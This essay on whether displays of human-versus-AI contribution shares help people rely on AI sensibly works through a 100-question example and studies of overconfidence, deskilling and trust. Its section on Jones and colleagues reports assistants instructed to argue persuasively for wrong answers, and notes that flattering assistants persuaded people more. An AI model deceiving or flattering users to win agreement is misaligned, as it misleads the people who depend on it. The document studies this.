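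Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same writing task and asking what percentage of the requirements came from the AI. They would then show half the people an accurate count of who wrote the words, and the other half an accurate count of who introduced the requirements. The word count doesn't measure who introduced the requirements, so if people who saw it still moved their estimates toward it, they would be answering a question about words instead of the one they were asked.

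## Does knowing the shares help people rely on AI sensibly?

People who see a record of their AI use often say they will change something. One student who used CoTrace wanted to write more specific prompts, and 19 of the 52 people who saw reports on their chat histories wanted to hand fewer judgments to AI. They could carry out either plan without getting better at judging when to rely on AI.

Two rates together measure how well a person's reliance on an AI is calibrated: the percentage of the AI's right answers that the person accepts, and the percentage of its wrong answers that the person rejects. Both are needed because someone who accepts every answer scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who rejects every answer scores the opposite.

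### A hundred questions

Suppose Dan answers 100 questions with an AI that is right on 80 of them. Whenever he rejects its answer, he works the question out himself and is right 60 per cent of the time.

| What Dan does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Rejects 20 answers at random | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 |
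| Rejects 12 wrong and 8 right answers | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |

In each of the two lower rows, Dan rejects 20 answers and gets 12 of those questions right by himself. The 8-point difference between the rows comes entirely from which answers he rejects.

If he rejects n answers and a fraction w of them are wrong, he gives up n(1 − w) right answers and gets 0.6n right himself. His score changes by:

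0.6n − n(1 − w) = n(w − 0.4)

Rejecting answers therefore improves his results only if more than 40 per cent of the ones he rejects are wrong. If he rejected answers at random, about 20 per cent of them would be wrong, so he has to be more than twice as good as chance at spotting the AI's mistakes. In practice it may be harder still, because the questions the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. If Dan is right on only 40 per cent of those questions, and on 65 per cent of the others, the figure in the bottom row falls from 84 to 82.

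A display that warns Dan "the AI did most of this" gives him no reason to reject one answer rather than another, because the warning is equally true of all 100. If it only makes him more suspicious, his score will fall. The warning helps if it leads him to check the answers and he finds the wrong ones. If Dan were more accurate than the AI, say right 90 per cent of the time, even rejecting answers at random would raise his score, though he would do better still to ignore the AI altogether.

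### Overestimating the result

Misjudging their share might still lead people to rely on AI poorly, by making them overconfident. If Tess believes the thesis was hers, she may think she understands the subject well and so check the AI's next suggestion less carefully. Researchers have found a good deal of overconfidence among people who use AI, but it isn't clear that it comes from claiming the AI's work as their own.

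Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside the problems and had to send it at least one message about each. On average, they got 12.98 right, about three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they thought they had got 16.50 right.

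The participants' other guesses suggest that they made this error because they overrated ChatGPT. They thought they would get 11.64 right without AI, so they knew that ChatGPT was helping them a lot. They also guessed that ChatGPT alone would get about 16.5 right, almost exactly what they later estimated for themselves. People who correctly believed that ChatGPT had done nearly all the work, but overrated it, would have given the same estimates. Showing participants their share wouldn't have corrected this mistake, but telling them how often ChatGPT solves such problems might have.

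People who scored higher on a questionnaire about technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their results less accurately. Learning about AI may not be the cause, because the questionnaire relies on people's descriptions of their own knowledge, and those who rate themselves highly on AI may also rate themselves highly on logic problems. The finding still suggests that knowing how language models work, or thinking one does, is not enough to judge a particular answer.

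Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves the most. In their statistical model, the effect disappeared when people used AI. The 110 lowest scorers still overestimated their scores by more on average (about 4.5 problems) than the 22 highest scorers (about 1.7). But scores depend partly on luck, and low scorers will include many people who were unlucky, so a gap like this can appear even if everyone is equally overconfident.

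The researchers later ran a second study with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that those who used AI still overestimated their scores, even when offered a bonus for an accurate estimate. They were also highly confident in individual answers, whether right or wrong. This matters more for reliance than the overall estimate does, because a person who feels equally sure of every answer doesn't know which ones to check.

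Dolan also reports that ChatGPT by itself scored higher than the people using it. Someone who accepted every answer, including the wrong ones, would get the same score as ChatGPT, so some people must have overridden right answers, as Dan does when he rejects answers at random, or written prompts that led to worse answers.

According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people did little that could have revealed a mistake. They rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, and often just pasted in the question and took the answer. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that this happens because people normally start checking their work when a task feels difficult, and an instant, fluent answer removes that feeling.

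People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They could use AI only on tasks that METR chose at random. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent, but tasks with AI had taken 19 per cent longer. METR's later data suggested that AI sped up work, though METR considered them unreliable because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The early result is therefore a poor guide to how useful AI is now, but it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helped them, even on work they did themselves. A record of who wrote the code wouldn't have corrected the programmers, because it doesn't show how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

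### An assistant that is always wrong

People may not need a display if they notice when an AI is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people notice, using assistants whose accuracy they controlled.

Participants first answered 30 questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

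The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. A "helpful" assistant argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" assistant did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" assistant never did. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its side.

Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others weren't told any answers until the end. The table shows the percentage who switched in the fifth conversation with an AI.

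| Experiment | Learned the correct answers? | Original answer to the fifth question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | Confident and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (same students) | No | Confident and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (386 adults) | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |

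Each student in Experiment 3 was in only one of the two feedback groups. About half saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and the percentages for that experiment exclude them.

People who learned the correct answers relied on the unhelpful assistant much less than on the helpful one, while those who didn't relied on both about equally. In Experiment 3, people without this feedback relied on the unhelpful assistant slightly more (48 per cent against 38), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Experiment 3 is the best evidence that feedback changed how people relied on the assistants, because the researchers assigned it at random, whereas they ran the first two experiments at different times.

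People trusted the AI before they had seen it build a good track record. In Experiment 4, 83 per cent of those who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50 per cent of those who disagreed with a human adviser. Trust in the AI mostly stayed high or fell when people saw it make mistakes. The human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the question, so the comparison doesn't show that people trust an AI more than a human expert.

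Even with feedback, people adjusted less than they could have. After the unhelpful assistant had given four wrong answers in a row, 61 per cent of the students in Experiment 1 still let it change their minds about a question they were unsure of. About 40 per cent would have switched by chance alone. The same students said they would be unlikely to follow its advice in real life, rating the likelihood at 2.5 out of 7 on average.

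### Trusting the assistant and trusting the answer

Learning how reliable an assistant is doesn't necessarily help people spot its mistakes. In Experiment 1, the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation was right for about half the students. Across the three groups, students accepted 76 per cent of its right answers and rejected 18 per cent of its wrong ones. They did no better than if they had accepted about four in five answers at random. Their accuracy on that question was 51 per cent before the conversation and 47 per cent after it.

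A good track record can make this worse, because people can't use it to predict an assistant's first mistake. In Experiment 3, the assistant was right in the first four conversations. In the fifth, every student who switched gave up a right answer. Of the students who had received feedback, 67 per cent switched, compared with 38 per cent of those who hadn't. The students with feedback had reason to switch, because they had just learned that the assistant had been right all four times and that two of their own confident answers were wrong.

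An assistant that is always wrong is unusually easy to deal with, because people can choose the other answer. If Dan learns that his AI is right 80 per cent of the time, he knows he should usually accept its answers, but he still doesn't know which 20 per cent to reject.

People were better at rejecting wrong answers when they already had a firm opinion. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments in which the assistant's record gave no clue about whether it was right. They estimate that when people were 90 per cent confident in their own answer, an assistant arguing for the truth persuaded them about 17 percentage points more often than one arguing for a falsehood. At 50 per cent confidence, the difference was about 1 point. People probably consult an AI mostly about things they are unsure of, so they may be worst at spotting its mistakes when they most want its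 help. But confidence isn't a safe guide either, since the questions were tricky and 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

Spotting a mistake also didn't make people more careful the next time. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, students without feedback who disagreed with the assistant accepted its answer 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. Yet by the fifth conversation, students who had faced four false answers trusted the assistant as much as those who had faced none. Students who rejected false answers may have been sure enough to keep their own, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

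Flattery may make people less critical. An assistant that flattered the person in its opening message was more likely to persuade them, even after accounting for how strongly the person first disagreed. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned flattery at random. But if flattery does have this effect, a chatbot that congratulates Tess on an idea it supplied could make her more likely to accept the idea.

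The results may not fully apply to ordinary use. Jones and colleagues did not pay people for right answers, and they measured opinions right after short conversations. They also told the assistant to defend falsehoods, whereas ordinary errors are mostly unintended and may come with less persuasive arguments. Experiments 1 to 3 used GPT-4.5 and Experiment 4 used GPT-5, and newer models have since replaced both. People who use a chatbot for months might learn more about its weaknesses than in five conversations, if they find out when it was wrong.

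### A share contains no feedback

A display like CoTrace's would probably have looked similar for the helpful and the unhelpful assistant, because with both, the AI supplied most of the arguments and the person chose an answer. It would therefore be a poor substitute for the feedback that made people more careful.

A general reminder isn't much of a substitute either. Participants in Experiment 1 read that "The advisor may not always be correct" and were told to think critically. Experiment 2 used the same procedure apart from the feedback, and about nine in ten people still switched to the assistant's answer. The warning may have had some effect, since there was no group without it to compare against, but it didn't teach people to tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one.

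A breakdown that shows Dan which claims came from the AI could still help him learn how reliable the AI is, because he can check those claims himself. How well this works depends on the task. A programmer can run code and see at once that it fails. A student planning a trip may not find out until the day of the trip that the walk from the museum is too long. For a thesis or a career decision, there may never be a clear answer.

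Designers could also record the results of these checks. A display might show that the AI supplied twelve factual claims, that Dan checked five, and that two of those five were false. This would give him some of the information that Jones and colleagues' participants received. But if he checks only the claims that look doubtful, the AI will seem less reliable than it is.

### Feedback on how much help people took

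The closest thing to a test of whether such displays improve reliance is an experiment on learning. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) asked 704 adults in Britain to practise fractions and then take a test without AI. During the ten practice problems, most had an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only if asked.

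Some people received feedback after each problem. A short text described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. Below it, a bar showed where the work fell on a four-step scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". Another group got no feedback but earned fewer points for a correct answer when they had asked for more help. A further group had both the feedback and the points scheme.

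| Group | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points scheme | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points scheme | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback asked for the complete answer less often and did better on the test, but the evidence is borderline. Maier and colleagues had decided in advance to test only for effects in the direction they expected, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. Tests for effects in either direction would have given about 0.05 and 0.06.

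About the same proportion of people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback (38 per cent) as without it (39 per cent), leaving out the groups with the points scheme. But after asking for one complete answer, people asked for another on the next problem 56 per cent of the time with feedback and 70 per cent without it, so the feedback seems to have interrupted a habit.

The feedback doesn't seem to have worked by giving people a more accurate picture of themselves. People who received it were not significantly better at predicting their test scores, or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Maier and colleagues also didn't ask people to estimate their share of the work. The bar may have had no effect of its own, since everyone who saw it also read an explanation of why asking for answers gives less practice. To test this, the researchers would have to show some people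 only the bar and others only the explanation.

The points scheme made people less likely to ask for any kind of help, but it did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. Using an AI less doesn't guarantee a better result, either for learners or for Dan with his 100 questions.

The experiment doesn't measure how well people calibrate their reliance on AI. The researchers had worked to make the assistant's answers correct, so people had few if any wrong answers to reject, and everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. The experiment also shows a limit of judging reliance by the two rates. Someone practising fractions may be wise to refuse a right answer in order to learn how to find it, a reason that doesn't apply to someone who just needs to halve a recipe.

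Maier and colleagues know of no earlier experiment that gave learners feedback on their own use of AI. The studies of CoTrace, Roop, HaLLMark and the chat-history reports didn't measure reliance calibration. So the claim that seeing contribution shares improves reliance hasn't been tested directly yet.

A direct test could use the invented example almost unchanged. Researchers would give people 50 questions and an AI that is right on 80 per cent of them, then randomly assign each person to see the shares, the correct answers, both or neither. Everyone would then answer another 50 questions with the same AI and no display. People would write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, so that researchers could tell whether they had switched to the AI's answer or already had the same one. If seeing the shares helped, people who had seen them would reject more of the wrong answers without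 also rejecting many more of the right ones. If they rejected more of both in equal proportion, the display would have made them more suspicious of the AI without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### When people think AI did the creative part

Drawing attention to the AI's part could also discourage people. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. The researchers asked them to help with a campaign to encourage drinking more water. Everyone saw the same three slogans, but the researchers told half the participants that a marketing professional had written them and the other half that AI software had.

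People who thought the slogans came from AI found the task very slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. They were also less likely to propose a slogan of their own when the researchers gave them the option. About 26 per cent of all participants proposed one, and the AI label lowered the rate by 3.4 percentage points, or roughly an eighth.

This is only indirect evidence about contribution displays, because the participants judged finished slogans and never worked with an AI. They had no contribution of their own to display, whereas CoTrace might show users that they did most of the goal shaping. The researchers recommend making individual contributions visible so that workers still feel their part matters. A display that emphasizes what the person decided might therefore have the opposite effect to the AI label.

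If a display did reduce effort, people might rely on AI less sensibly, because checking its work takes effort. Someone who feels that the AI has already done the part that matters may not look up its claims. The label also made people trust AI less to write good slogans, and they rated identical slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. This lower opinion doesn't make up for less checking, because it had nothing to do with the slogans' quality. A person who becomes more sceptical in this way will reject good suggestions along with bad ones.
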